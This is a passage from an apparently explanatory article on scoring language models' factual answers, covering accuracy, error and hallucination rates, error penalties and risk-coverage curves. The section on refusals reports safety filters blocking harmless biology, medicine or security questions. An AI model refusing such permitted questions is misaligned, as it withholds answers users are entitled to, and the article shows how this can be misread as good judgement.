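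| Grok 4 | 49% | 2 | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 7 | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 has by far the lowest accuracy, but it made far fewer errors than GPT-5 or Grok 4 and slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer who saw only the accuracy column would probably rank it last, though it has the second-best net score.

Google reported Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified but not its error rate, which can also be estimated from the model's result on the original SimpleQA. Almost all of its non-correct responses on that test were wrong answers. If it behaved the same way on SimpleQA Verified, its error rate there was about 27%, a little higher than the 25% suggested by its AA-Omniscience results.

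Scores from different runs of the same benchmark can differ by several points. In OpenAI's results, gpt-5-thinking-mini had an accuracy of 22% and an error rate of 26%. Kalai and colleagues later tested what they call GPT-5-mini at default settings and got 16.0% and 20.8%. For o4-mini, accuracy was 24% in OpenAI's results and 20.6% in theirs. o4-mini made about 2.9 times as many errors as the newer model in OpenAI's results and 3.7 times as many in those of Kalai and colleagues. A reader who took one model's accuracy from OpenAI and the other's from Kalai and colleagues would get the size of the gap wrong.

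#### SimpleQA Verified and FACTS

SimpleQA Verified keeps the three grades and uses the F-score as its headline measure.

Google's FACTS suite averages accuracy over four tests, in which models answer from memory, search the web, interpret images, or write from a supplied document. In the document test, graders also reject responses that don't properly address the request, so a model can't do well just by saying very little. The average is convenient for ranking models, but it hides how errors and abstentions are split and how accuracy differs between the tests. A model that scores 90% with documents and 50% from memory has the same average over those two tests as one that scores 70% on both.

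#### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience has four grades: correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. If *C*, *P*, *W* and *A* are the numbers of responses with each grade, Jackson and colleagues define the benchmark's three measures as follows:

- Accuracy is *C* / (*C* + *P* + *W* + *A*).
- The Omniscience Index is 100 × (*C* − *W*) / (*C* + *P* + *W* + *A*). Artificial Analysis now calls it the Net Score.
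- The hallucination rate is *W* / (*P* + *W* + *A*).

Before each question, the model is instructed to answer only if it is confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A high hallucination rate on this test therefore means the model guessed despite being told not to. The model's rate could be higher in a product without that instruction.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original 6,000 questions with version 1.1, which has 3,000. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected some, and added new ones. It also uses a different AI model as the grader. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so readers need to know which version a score comes from.

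### Recovering the full split

Any two of AA-Omniscience's three measures are enough to calculate the third and the error rate. With all figures written as fractions (so an index of 13 becomes 0.13), the formulas are:

- Error rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)
- Error rate = accuracy − net score
- Accuracy = (net score + hallucination rate) / (1 + hallucination rate)

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 54% and hallucination rate of 88% mean that it answered about 40% of all questions wrong, which leaves about 6% for abstentions and partly correct answers. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports 43% accuracy and a 58% hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, which means that the model answered about 33% wrong and abstained or was partly correct on about 24%. The article's index scores for the two models, 13 and 10, match these results to within a point.

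The article wrongly describes the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. The mistake is easy to spot with Gemini 3 Pro but harder with Claude Opus 4.5, because the two Opus scores, 43% and 58%, add up to 101%, which looks like a rounding error. A reader who trusted the description would conclude that Opus never abstained, but it gave no full answer to about a quarter of the questions.

The recovered figures also show that each model was right about 57% of the time when it gave a definite answer, which the hallucination rates obscure. Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate is 30 points higher because it answered many more questions, not because its answers were less reliable. A user who checks every answer might prefer Gemini because it gives more correct ones. Someone who acts on answers without checking would have to decide whether 11 more correct answers per hundred questions are worth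 7 more wrong ones.

#### Partly correct answers

The formulas can't separate abstentions from partly correct answers, which are usually few but not always negligible. In Jackson and colleagues' first results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, so it gave correct or incorrect answers to about 38% of the questions. But the researchers also report that every model attempted at least 42%, so at least about 4% of Haiku's responses must have been partly correct.

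Counting all of the remaining 62% as abstentions would make Haiku look slightly more cautious than it was. Whether a partly correct answer is harmless depends on the question. Rounding 24.8 to 25 may not matter in conversation but could matter in an engineering calculation.

### Why the hallucination rate can mislead

Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the hallucination rate is the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. This is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often users will see a wrong answer, and it can rise when a model improves.

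Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. Its hallucination rate, calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 50%. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on. It now gets 70 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its hallucination rate has risen to 67%, although it knows more and makes the same number of errors.

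A model that knows very little can also have an excellent hallucination rate. On the September 2026 leaderboard for the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve this by abstaining on almost every question, which makes it safe but not very useful.

At the other extreme, a knowledgeable model may rank badly. Claude Fable 5 led on accuracy but came 15th on this measure. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 65% and an index score of 43, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions and had a hallucination rate of about 63%.

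Readers should be especially careful with a composite score that includes the hallucination rate. Suppose the model with 60 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 abstentions guesses on 10 of the questions it used to leave unanswered, and gets half of them right. The three measures disagree about whether this was an improvement:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 65% |
| Net score | 40 | 40 |
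| Hallucination rate | 50% | 71% |
| Points towards the Intelligence Index, out of 15 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

The guesses raise accuracy, leave the net score unchanged, and lower the Intelligence Index. How heavily to penalise a wrong answer depends on the user, but a reader should at least know which of these scoring rules produced a ranking.

### Leaderboard figures from 2026

Leaderboards from different months show how the balance between correct answers and errors has changed. The error and hallucination rates for the Claude models below are calculated from rounded accuracy and net scores, so the error rates could be off by about a point and the hallucination rates by several.

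| Model | Month and test version | Accuracy | Net score | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April, v1 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August, v1 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August, v1 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September, v1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December, v1.1 | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in April, it had the highest accuracy of any model tested so far. But its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. A model's error rate can never exceed its hallucination rate, so even without knowing Opus's accuracy, a reader can tell that it was wrong on less than 36% of all questions, compared with about 37% for GPT-5.5.

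Fable 5.1 gained about two points of accuracy over Fable 5, but its error rate also rose by about two points, and its net score didn't change. Anthropic found roughly the same thing in its own comparison of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the versions of these models with fewer safeguards.

Fable 5.2's accuracy is 12 points higher than Fable 5.1's, but its results come from a newer version of the test. Artificial Analysis says most models score lower on the new version, 1.1, because it leaves out the easy questions. The real improvement may therefore be larger than 12 points, though only running both models on the same version could settle this.

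In September, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" reasoning setting, one point ahead of Fable 5.1, despite lower accuracy. Its accuracy was at most 65%, so its error rate was at most 21%, compared with about 24% for Fable 5.1. The one-point lead means little, because with 6,000 questions each net score has a margin of error of about two points.

#### The latest hallucination rates

In late October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis published hallucination rates for four newer models, ranging from 4% to 59%. A model's error rate also depends on its accuracy, so this range doesn't mean that one model makes 15 times as many errors as another.

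The leaderboard's rankings put an upper limit on each model's accuracy. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2 held the three highest net scores at different settings. The lowest of the three was 64, so any other model must have scored 64 or less. Combining that limit with a model's hallucination rate gives the highest accuracy it could have had and its lowest possible error rate. The last column shows what each model's error rate would be at 50% accuracy.

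| Model | Hallucination rate | Highest possible accuracy | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% | 77% | 13% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 76% | 12% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 68% | 4% | 6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 65% | 1% | 2% |

These limits assume that all four rates come from version 1.1. If so, both Gemini models made fewer errors than the other two, whatever the four models' accuracy was. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 11% of the questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on at least 12%. The limits don't show how many correct answers the Gemini models lost by abstaining. Artificial Analysis charts accuracy on the same page as the hallucination rate, so a buyer can use a model's accuracy to replace these limits with an estimate.

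The reasoning setting can matter as much as the choice of model. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at the high setting, but Artificial Analysis lists it as 4% at the medium setting. A company that chooses Carbon for its low rate should check that its product uses the setting that was tested.

#### One name for two measures

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. The higher accuracy left fewer questions to get wrong, so the error rate fell by a larger proportion than the hallucination rate, at least 45%.

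OpenAI reports Astra's hallucination rate as a share of all its responses to flagged conversations, while Artificial Analysis reports it as a share of the model's non-correct responses to short expert questions. If Astra's accuracy on those questions were 60%, its 51% hallucination rate would mean that about 20% of all its answers were wrong. OpenAI could accurately report a rate of a few percent for ordinary conversations without contradicting the 51%.

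Artificial Analysis changed the questions between Astra's 51% result and GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% result, so the higher rate doesn't establish that the newer model guesses more. Removing easy questions changes the mix of questions that a model gets wrong or declines, so the rate can differ even if the model's behaviour doesn't.

### Refusals and fallback models

A model may fail to answer a factual question for reasons unrelated to its factual recall. Safety filters sometimes block harmless questions about biology, medicine or computer security, which are close to topics in AA-Omniscience. Some products pass a blocked question to another model, called a fallback.

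How the tester counts blocked questions can change the results noticeably. Suppose that, without filters, a model would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 wrongly, and abstain on 100. A filter then blocks 50 questions, which are no harder or easier for the model than the rest. If a fallback model takes over, it gets 25 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 5.

| Treatment of the blocked questions | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Hallucination rate |
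|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 67% |
| Count them as abstentions | 66.5% | 19.0% | 14.5% | 57% |
| Score the fallback model's answers | 69.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 68% |
| Leave them out of the total | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 67% |

Counting questions blocked by a filter as abstentions lowers the hallucination rate by 10 points, although the model is no better at recognising what it doesn't know. A reader could easily mistake an overactive filter for good judgement by the model. The filter also reduces accuracy, so the model can look less knowledgeable than it is.

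Artificial Analysis acknowledges that its scores may be lower when every available service for a model blocks a question, but says the effect isn't material. It also notes fallbacks in its leaderboard entries. In August, for example, Claude Fable 5's entry listed Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and the entries for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 list "Default Fallback". A buyer can see from these labels that the score belongs to a combination of models, but not how many of the answers came from the fallback or how accurate those answers were.

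The effect of a fallback can be hard to separate from other factors, as in the case of Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 43, while Anthropic reported the equivalent of 57 for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Anthropic used only the benchmark's public questions. If there were 600, as in the original public set, Anthropic's score has a margin of error of about six points, which is too small to explain the 14-point gap.

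The fallback probably can't explain the whole gap either. If the fallback model had a net score of 37, as Claude Opus 5 did in August, it would have had to answer 70% of the questions to lower the combined score from 57 to 43. Even a fallback with a net score of zero would have had to answer about a quarter of them. Differences in prompts, graders or reasoning settings may account for some of the gap. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, although Jackson and colleagues found at launch that models performed similarly on the public questions and the full set. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, a tester would need to run both versions of the model on the same questions with the same grader, and count how many the fallback answered.

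## Comparing two models once an error has a price

If one model has both a higher accuracy and a lower error rate than another, it is the better choice however serious an error is. When Kalai and colleagues ran four models on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on both measures. More often, one model gives more correct answers and the other makes fewer errors. To choose between them, a buyer has to decide how many correct answers make up for one wrong one. This number is the error penalty, L. If a correct answer saves an office worker five minutes and a wrong one takes fifteen minutes to fix, L is 3.

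### When answering pays

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the cost-based approach to abstention. The same reasoning applies to a language model that can say "I don't know".

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention earns nothing. If *p* is the chance that the model's answer is right, then:

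1. Answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × L points on average.
2. Answering beats abstaining when that is more than zero, which means *p* × (1 + L) > L.
3. The model should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than L / (1 + L). This is the answering threshold, t.

| Error penalty (L) | Answering threshold (t) | Mix of answers that breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Any |
| 1 | 50% | 1 right for each wrong |
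| 3 | 75% | 3 right for each wrong |
| 9 | 90% | 9 right for each wrong |

Machine-learning papers usually write the rule differently. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), an error has a penalty of 1, an abstention has a penalty of *c*, a fraction between 0 and 1, and the system abstains when its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. The two versions are equivalent when *c* is 1 / (1 + L), because an error scores 1 + L points less than a correct answer and an abstention scores 1 point less.

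Applying the rule doesn't require the model's exact chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the threshold is 80%. A model should answer if its chance is known to be above 80%, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

A model's confidence does need to be on the correct side of the threshold. Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. With L at 3, a model with 90% confidence in its answers will give them. If those answers are right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 0.6 points per question.

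Chow also showed that when a system follows the rule, the slope of the tradeoff curve between errors and abstentions equals the penalty for abstaining, *c*. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the result. With L at 3, *c* is one quarter, so abstaining on another 100 borderline questions would avoid 25 errors and give up 75 correct answers. These cancel out, so the model gains nothing by abstaining more or less often.

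### A model's value as a straight line

A buyer can apply the same scoring to a model's published results:

- Value per question = accuracy − L × error rate.

Plotted against L, this is a straight line. It starts at the model's accuracy when L is zero and falls more steeply the higher the error rate. Always abstaining is worth zero at any L, so a model is worth using only while its line is above zero. Two other numbers follow from the formula:

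- The break-even penalty, where a model's line reaches zero, is accuracy / error rate.
- The crossover, where two models are worth the same, is the difference in their accuracies divided by the difference in their error rates.

The line is straight only if the model behaves the same way at every penalty. A model that is told the penalty might abstain more as the penalty rises.

The next table applies the formula to OpenAI's SimpleQA results for o4-mini (24% right, 75% wrong) and gpt-5-thinking-mini (22% right, 26% wrong). Values are in points per 100 questions.

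| Error penalty (L) | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 0.04 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 14 |
| 0.85 | −40 | 0 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini is the better choice only when L is below about 0.04, which means that a user would accept 25 wrong answers to get one more right. That might suit someone looking for crossword ideas who can check each one at a glance. From there up to about 0.85, gpt-5-thinking-mini is better and worth using. Above 0.85, a buyer would do better with no answers at all to questions this hard.

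Kalai and colleagues reran this comparison and got a similar result, with a crossover at about 0.08 and a break-even penalty of about 0.77 for the newer model.

In other comparisons, the lower error rate can matter over a wide range of penalties or not at all. The figures below come from AA-Omniscience, version 1.

| More accurate model | Model with fewer errors | Crossover | Break-even penalties |
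|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (54% right, 40% wrong) | Claude Opus 4.5 (43% right, 33% wrong) | 1.5 | 1.3 and 1.3 |
| GPT-5.5 (57% right, 37% wrong) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (55% right, 22% wrong) | 0.13 | 1.5 and 2.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro is worth more than Claude Opus 4.5 until L reaches about 1.5. But both models fall below zero at about 1.3, and above that point abstaining on every question is better than using either. Opus's lower error rate therefore never makes it the best choice on these questions. Rounding in the published figures could create a narrow range near 1.3 where Opus leads, but both models are worth almost nothing there.

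Based on results that Artificial Analysis published in spring 2026 and a few months earlier, the lower error rate decides the choice between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at almost every value of L. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the better choice for any L between about 0.13 and 2.5.

The two comparisons differ so much because of how often each model is right when it answers. A model breaks even when the share of its answers that are right equals the answering threshold. So a model with lower accuracy and fewer errors can be the best choice at some penalty only if it is right more often than the other model when it answers. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are both right about 57% of the time when they answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro is right about 71% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 61%.

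The ranking of current models also depends on L. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 79% right and about 12% wrong, breaks even at an L of about 6.6. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate on the same leaderboard is 4%. If its accuracy were 50%, it would overtake Fable 5.2 once L passed 2.9, and if its accuracy were 60%, once L passed about 1.8. A buyer who places a high penalty on errors could easily choose the wrong model by picking the one at the top of the leaderboard.

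### A worked purchase

Suppose the staff of a machine parts company answer customers' technical questions. The company estimates that each correct answer from a model saves $6 of staff time and each wrong one costs $30 in returned parts and apologies. L is therefore 5, and the answering threshold is 83%.

The company tests two models on 1,000 questions from its own records, with these invented results:

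| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 80% |
| Wrong | 8% | 2% |
| Abstained | 2% | 18% |
| Value per question | $3.00 | $4.20 |
| Value after paying $2 per handover | $2.96 | $3.84 |

Suppose a correct answer is worth $6 and an error costs $30. Model A answers 90% of questions correctly and 8% incorrectly, so it is worth $3.00 per question. Model B's accuracy is ten points lower, but it is worth $1.20 more per question because it makes a quarter as many errors.

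The fourth row includes no extra cost for an abstention, because a member of staff answers the question just as they would have without the model. In practice, the customer has already waited, and the employee has to read the exchange before replying. If this costs $2 per abstention, Model B's lead shrinks because it abstains more often, but it is still 88 cents per question, or $88,000 a year on 100,000 questions. Model A would become the better choice only if each abstention cost more than $7.50.

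A handover cost also lowers the answering threshold. An abstention is now worth $8 less than a correct answer, and an error is worth $36 less, so the threshold is 1 − 8/36, or 78%. A model that always abstains now loses the company $2 per question instead of breaking even, so the company should compare each model with having no model at all.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a similar calculation that also includes the cost of running the model and the time users spend waiting. They define the price of an error or an abstention as the most the organisation deploying the model would pay to avoid one. They suggest that errors in medical note-taking probably cost more than $100 each, while errors in an online shop's search might cost about $1.

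Zellinger and Thomson advise buyers who don't know their exact prices to try a range of them, since the same model often stays best throughout. For the parts company, with a $2 handover cost, Model B is the better choice whenever an error costs more than about $15. The company can therefore be quite unsure of its $30 estimate and still choose correctly.

The comparison also needs enough questions. With 1,000, the $1.20 gap between the models has a margin of error of about 70 cents. With 200, the margin would be about $1.55, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

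### What a net score assumes

A net score is a model's value when L is 1, so it implies that a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues say this threshold doesn't suit every use but is arguably better than the 0% threshold that accuracy implies. Either threshold would serve the parts company badly.

Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, which rewards accuracy and a low hallucination rate separately, doesn't correspond to any fixed L. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the AA-Omniscience questions, all of which it had left unanswered, its value would rise at every L. But its hallucination rate would also rise, and the benchmark's contribution to its index score would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00.

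### Who can set the penalty

A developer can't choose one L for all its customers. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They also note that OpenAI's published rules for its models only rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking is consistent with any L greater than zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) drew a similar distinction between tasks when it launched its benchmark, arguing that a failed attempt can still be useful in coding but that a model should never make up facts.

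The organisation deploying a model usually knows its costs best, but even a careful estimate can be badly wrong. Zellinger and Thomson put the price of an error in medical diagnosis at about $1,000. But they calculate it by multiplying an average malpractice payment of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which comes to $333. Both figures leave out the harm to patients who never sue. A hospital that used either would be basing L on its own losses, and a patient would probably set it much higher. Doctors face a similar choice when they weigh missed diagnoses against unnecessary treatment, and medical researchers measure this trade-off with net benefit.

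If a developer publishes both accuracy and the error rate, a hospital, a patient group and a regulator can each apply their own penalty for errors to the same results.

### Test questions and a buyer's own questions

Benchmark designers deliberately choose difficult questions, and Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's relative reliability will be the same on questions of different difficulty. They also found models from three companies led in the benchmark's six subject areas, so a law firm and a software company might need different models even if they had the same L.

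Easier questions can change whether a model is worth using without changing which model is better. Suppose that 90% of a buyer's questions are easy, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each get 99% of those right and 1% wrong. The other 10% are like the ones in AA-Omniscience. At $6 for a correct answer and $30 for an error, with no handover cost, the models are worth:

| Questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
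|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience only | −$8.90 | −$7.34 |
| 90% easy, 10% like AA-Omniscience | $4.19 | $4.34 |

The crossover is still about 1.5, because the easy questions add the same amount to both models' results. But the break-even penalties rise from about 1.3 to around 20, so both models are well worth using at L = 5. Opus's lower error rate never decided the choice on the benchmark alone, but it now makes Opus the better purchase by about 15 cents a question. A buyer can therefore get some idea of which model to prefer from a benchmark, but needs a sample of its own questions to find out whether either is good enough.

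The buyer can also use its own sample to check whether the errors are equally serious. Using a single L assumes every wrong answer costs the same, but one model may mostly get delivery dates wrong while another recommends parts that don't fit. If the parts company puts a price on each error it finds in the test, it can use the total in place of $30 times the number of errors.

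## Drawing and reading a risk-coverage curve

A published accuracy and error rate describe a model at one operating point, meaning its balance between answering and abstaining during the test. The parts company knew that one model abstained on 18% of its questions and the other on 2%, but not how many errors the second model would make if it also abstained on 18%. A risk-coverage curve shows what share of a model's answers are wrong at every level of coverage.

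The curve comes from research on selective classification. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) adopted that name for what Chow and others had studied as classification with a reject option. It defines a selective classifier as a predictor that produces answers and a selection function that determines which of them to release. The two can differ in quality, so a model may be very accurate even though its confidence scores don't indicate which answers are wrong.

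In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) added only the selection function to image classifiers that were already trained. A tester can do the same with a language model.

### From confidence values to a curve

The selection function usually compares a confidence value with a cutoff. For question *i*, let *g*ᵢ be 1 if the confidence is at or above the cutoff and 0 if it is below. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over N questions:

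- Coverage = (sum of all *g*ᵢ) / N
- Selective risk = (sum of all *e*ᵢ × *g*ᵢ) / (sum of all *g*ᵢ)

These are the familiar (C + W) / N and W / (C + W), calculated for one cutoff. To draw the whole curve, a tester follows these steps:

1. Collect an answer and a confidence value for every question, and grade the answers.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Set the cutoff so high that only the top answer counts, and calculate coverage and selective risk.
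4. Lower the cutoff to admit the next answer, recalculate, and continue until every answer is in.
5. Plot selective risk against coverage.

The first step is difficult because some models abstain unprompted. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on 33% of SimpleQA questions, so a curve from that run would stop at 67% coverage. To draw the rest, the tester has to ask for a best guess on every question, and the model may behave differently under that instruction.

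Suppose two new models, A and B, each answer ten questions. Listed from most to least confident, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, A's results are 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 and B's are 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 0 1.

| Answers given | Coverage | A's latest answer | A's selective risk | B's latest answer | B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Right | 0% | Wrong | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | Right | 0% | Right | 50% |
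| 3 | 30% | Right | 0% | Right | 33% |
| 4 | 40% | Wrong | 25% | Wrong | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | Right | 20% | Right | 40% |
| 6 | 60% | Right | 17% | Wrong | 50% |
| 7 | 70% | Wrong | 29% | Right | 43% |
| 8 | 80% | Wrong | 38% | Right | 38% |
| 9 | 90% | Right | 33% | Wrong | 44% |
| 10 | 100% | Wrong | 40% | Right | 40% |

Both models have 60% accuracy, but at half coverage, model A is wrong on 20% of its answers and model B on 40%. Randomly ordering the answers would also give an expected risk of 40% at every coverage, so B's confidence values don't help decide when to abstain.

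On a real curve, the error rate can fall steeply as coverage decreases. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots a curve for a classifier that sorts photographs into 100 categories. The classifier was wrong on about 29% of all the pictures, but on only about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

A reader should check the axes before comparing two charts. El-Yaniv and Wiener put risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical one, but most later papers do the reverse. Some plot accuracy instead of risk, so a higher line is better. The low-coverage end of any curve is noisy because it is based on few answers. At 10% coverage on a 1,000-question test, risk is estimated from only 100 answers, and an observed risk of 5% has a margin of error of about four points.

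### Choosing a point on the curve

A buyer who knows the error penalty, L, can use the curve to pick a cutoff. The table gives the total value, in points, of models A and B over the ten questions.

| Error penalty (L) | Either model, answering everything | A at its best cutoff | B at its best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 (10 answers) | 6 (10 answers) |
| 1 | 2 | 4 (6 answers) | 2 (8 or 10 answers) |
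| 3 | −6 | 3 (3 answers) | 0 (no answers) |

At L = 3, neither model is worth using if it answers every question. A becomes useful once it answers only the three questions it is most confident about, but no cutoff makes B better than abstaining on every question. A buyer should choose the cutoff on one set of questions and measure the result on another, because a cutoff chosen for scoring best on these ten questions will partly reflect luck.

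Only the order of the confidence values affects the curve. Two models that give the same answers and rank them identically will have the same curve, even if one's confidences range from 98% to 99% and the other's from 10% to 90%. The curve therefore doesn't measure calibration, such as whether answers given 90% confidence are right nine times out of ten.

### Why the area is another single number

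Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, abbreviated AURC. Geifman and colleagues calculate it as the average of the selective risks at all N cutoffs, so a smaller area is better. For model A this is (0 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 + … + 0.40) / 10, or about 0.20, compared with about 0.49 for model B.

The area ranks these two models correctly, but it can easily mislead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that the area estimates the selective risk a user would get on average after picking a target coverage at random. Hardly any user would choose coverage that way. A company that needs a model to answer at least 70% of its customers gains nothing from good results at 10% coverage, but the area gives results at 10% and 70% coverage equal weight.

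Two more invented models show how much this can matter. Model C's results are 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0, and model D's are 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1. Their curves cross. At 30% coverage, C is wrong on a third of its answers and D on none. At 70% coverage, C is wrong on 14% and D on 43%, and C's error rate stays lower up to full coverage. But D ranks better by area, with 0.26 to C's 0.30.

The problem comes from C's wrong answer at the very top, which counts at every cutoff and makes up all of the risk at the first. That one error adds 0.29 to the area, compared with 0.01 for the error at the bottom. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in real image data. One method had higher accuracy and a better confidence ranking than another, but a worse area, because of a few confident errors on pictures with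 ambiguous or wrong labels. Factual benchmarks also have mistakes in their answer keys, and each mistake can make a confident right answer count as a confident error.

The area also combines a model's accuracy with how well its confidence values rank its answers. On a large test, a model with 90% accuracy and random confidence values would have an area of 0.10, and a model with 60% accuracy and a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.09. The two models would suit very different uses despite their similar areas.

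#### Proposed corrections

Geifman and colleagues tried to measure how well a model ranks its answers by confidence, separately from how many it gets right, with the excess area. They take the area under the risk-coverage curve and subtract the area the same answers would have if every right answer ranked ahead of every wrong one. For a model with an overall error rate of *r*, this perfect ranking has an area of about *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that the excess area still depends heavily on the model's accuracy, and proposes rescaling it so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Traub and colleagues object that the rescaled version still gives too much weight to confident errors.

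Traub and colleagues' alternative, the generalised area, averages the error rate at each cutoff instead of the selective risk. A confident error still counts more than an unconfident one, but in proportion to its rank. When they compared 13 confidence methods on six image data sets, switching to the generalised area changed the top three methods on five of the six.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
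| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Area | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Excess area | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Generalised area | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Coverage with selective risk of at most 20% | 60% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The generalised area ranks C first, which seems right for most users. But someone who wants only the three safest answers should choose D, and the ranking would mislead them. Traub and colleagues suggest measuring only part of the area when some coverages are irrelevant. They recommend using areas to develop and compare methods, and treat a particular application as a separate task with its own operating point.

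The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a buyer. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes the two ways to set such a target. A buyer can fix the highest acceptable risk and look for the most coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and look for the least risk. Either way, the buyer gets a number to act on without having to consider coverages that nobody will use.

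### Where the confidence value comes from

A curve describes a model together with a particular source of confidence. In an ImageNet test by Geifman and El-Yaniv, a classifier at 60% coverage was wrong on 10% of its answers with one confidence method and more than 20% with another. For language models, there are three main sources:

| Source | How a tester gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities the model gave to the words, or parts of words, in its answer | Some providers don't expose them |
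| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage with the answer, or ask afterwards whether the answer is true | It depends on the wording of the request |
| Agreement | Ask the question several times and count matching answers | It costs more, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

Researchers often compare these sources by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence values score 0.5. Models A and B score 0.79 and 0.42.

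Token probabilities work well as confidence scores for small open models. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions. A measure based on the answer's first token averaged an AUROC of 0.875 on one set and 0.764 on the other, slightly better than agreement between repeated answers. The models' stated confidence averaged only 0.700.

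Stated confidence did much better in a test of newer commercial models. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Confidence stated alongside the answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.790 and 0.765 for agreement with three further answers. Agreement did worse partly because the models repeated their wrong answers. All three further answers matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These figures are rough because there were so few errors, and the two studies used different models and questions.

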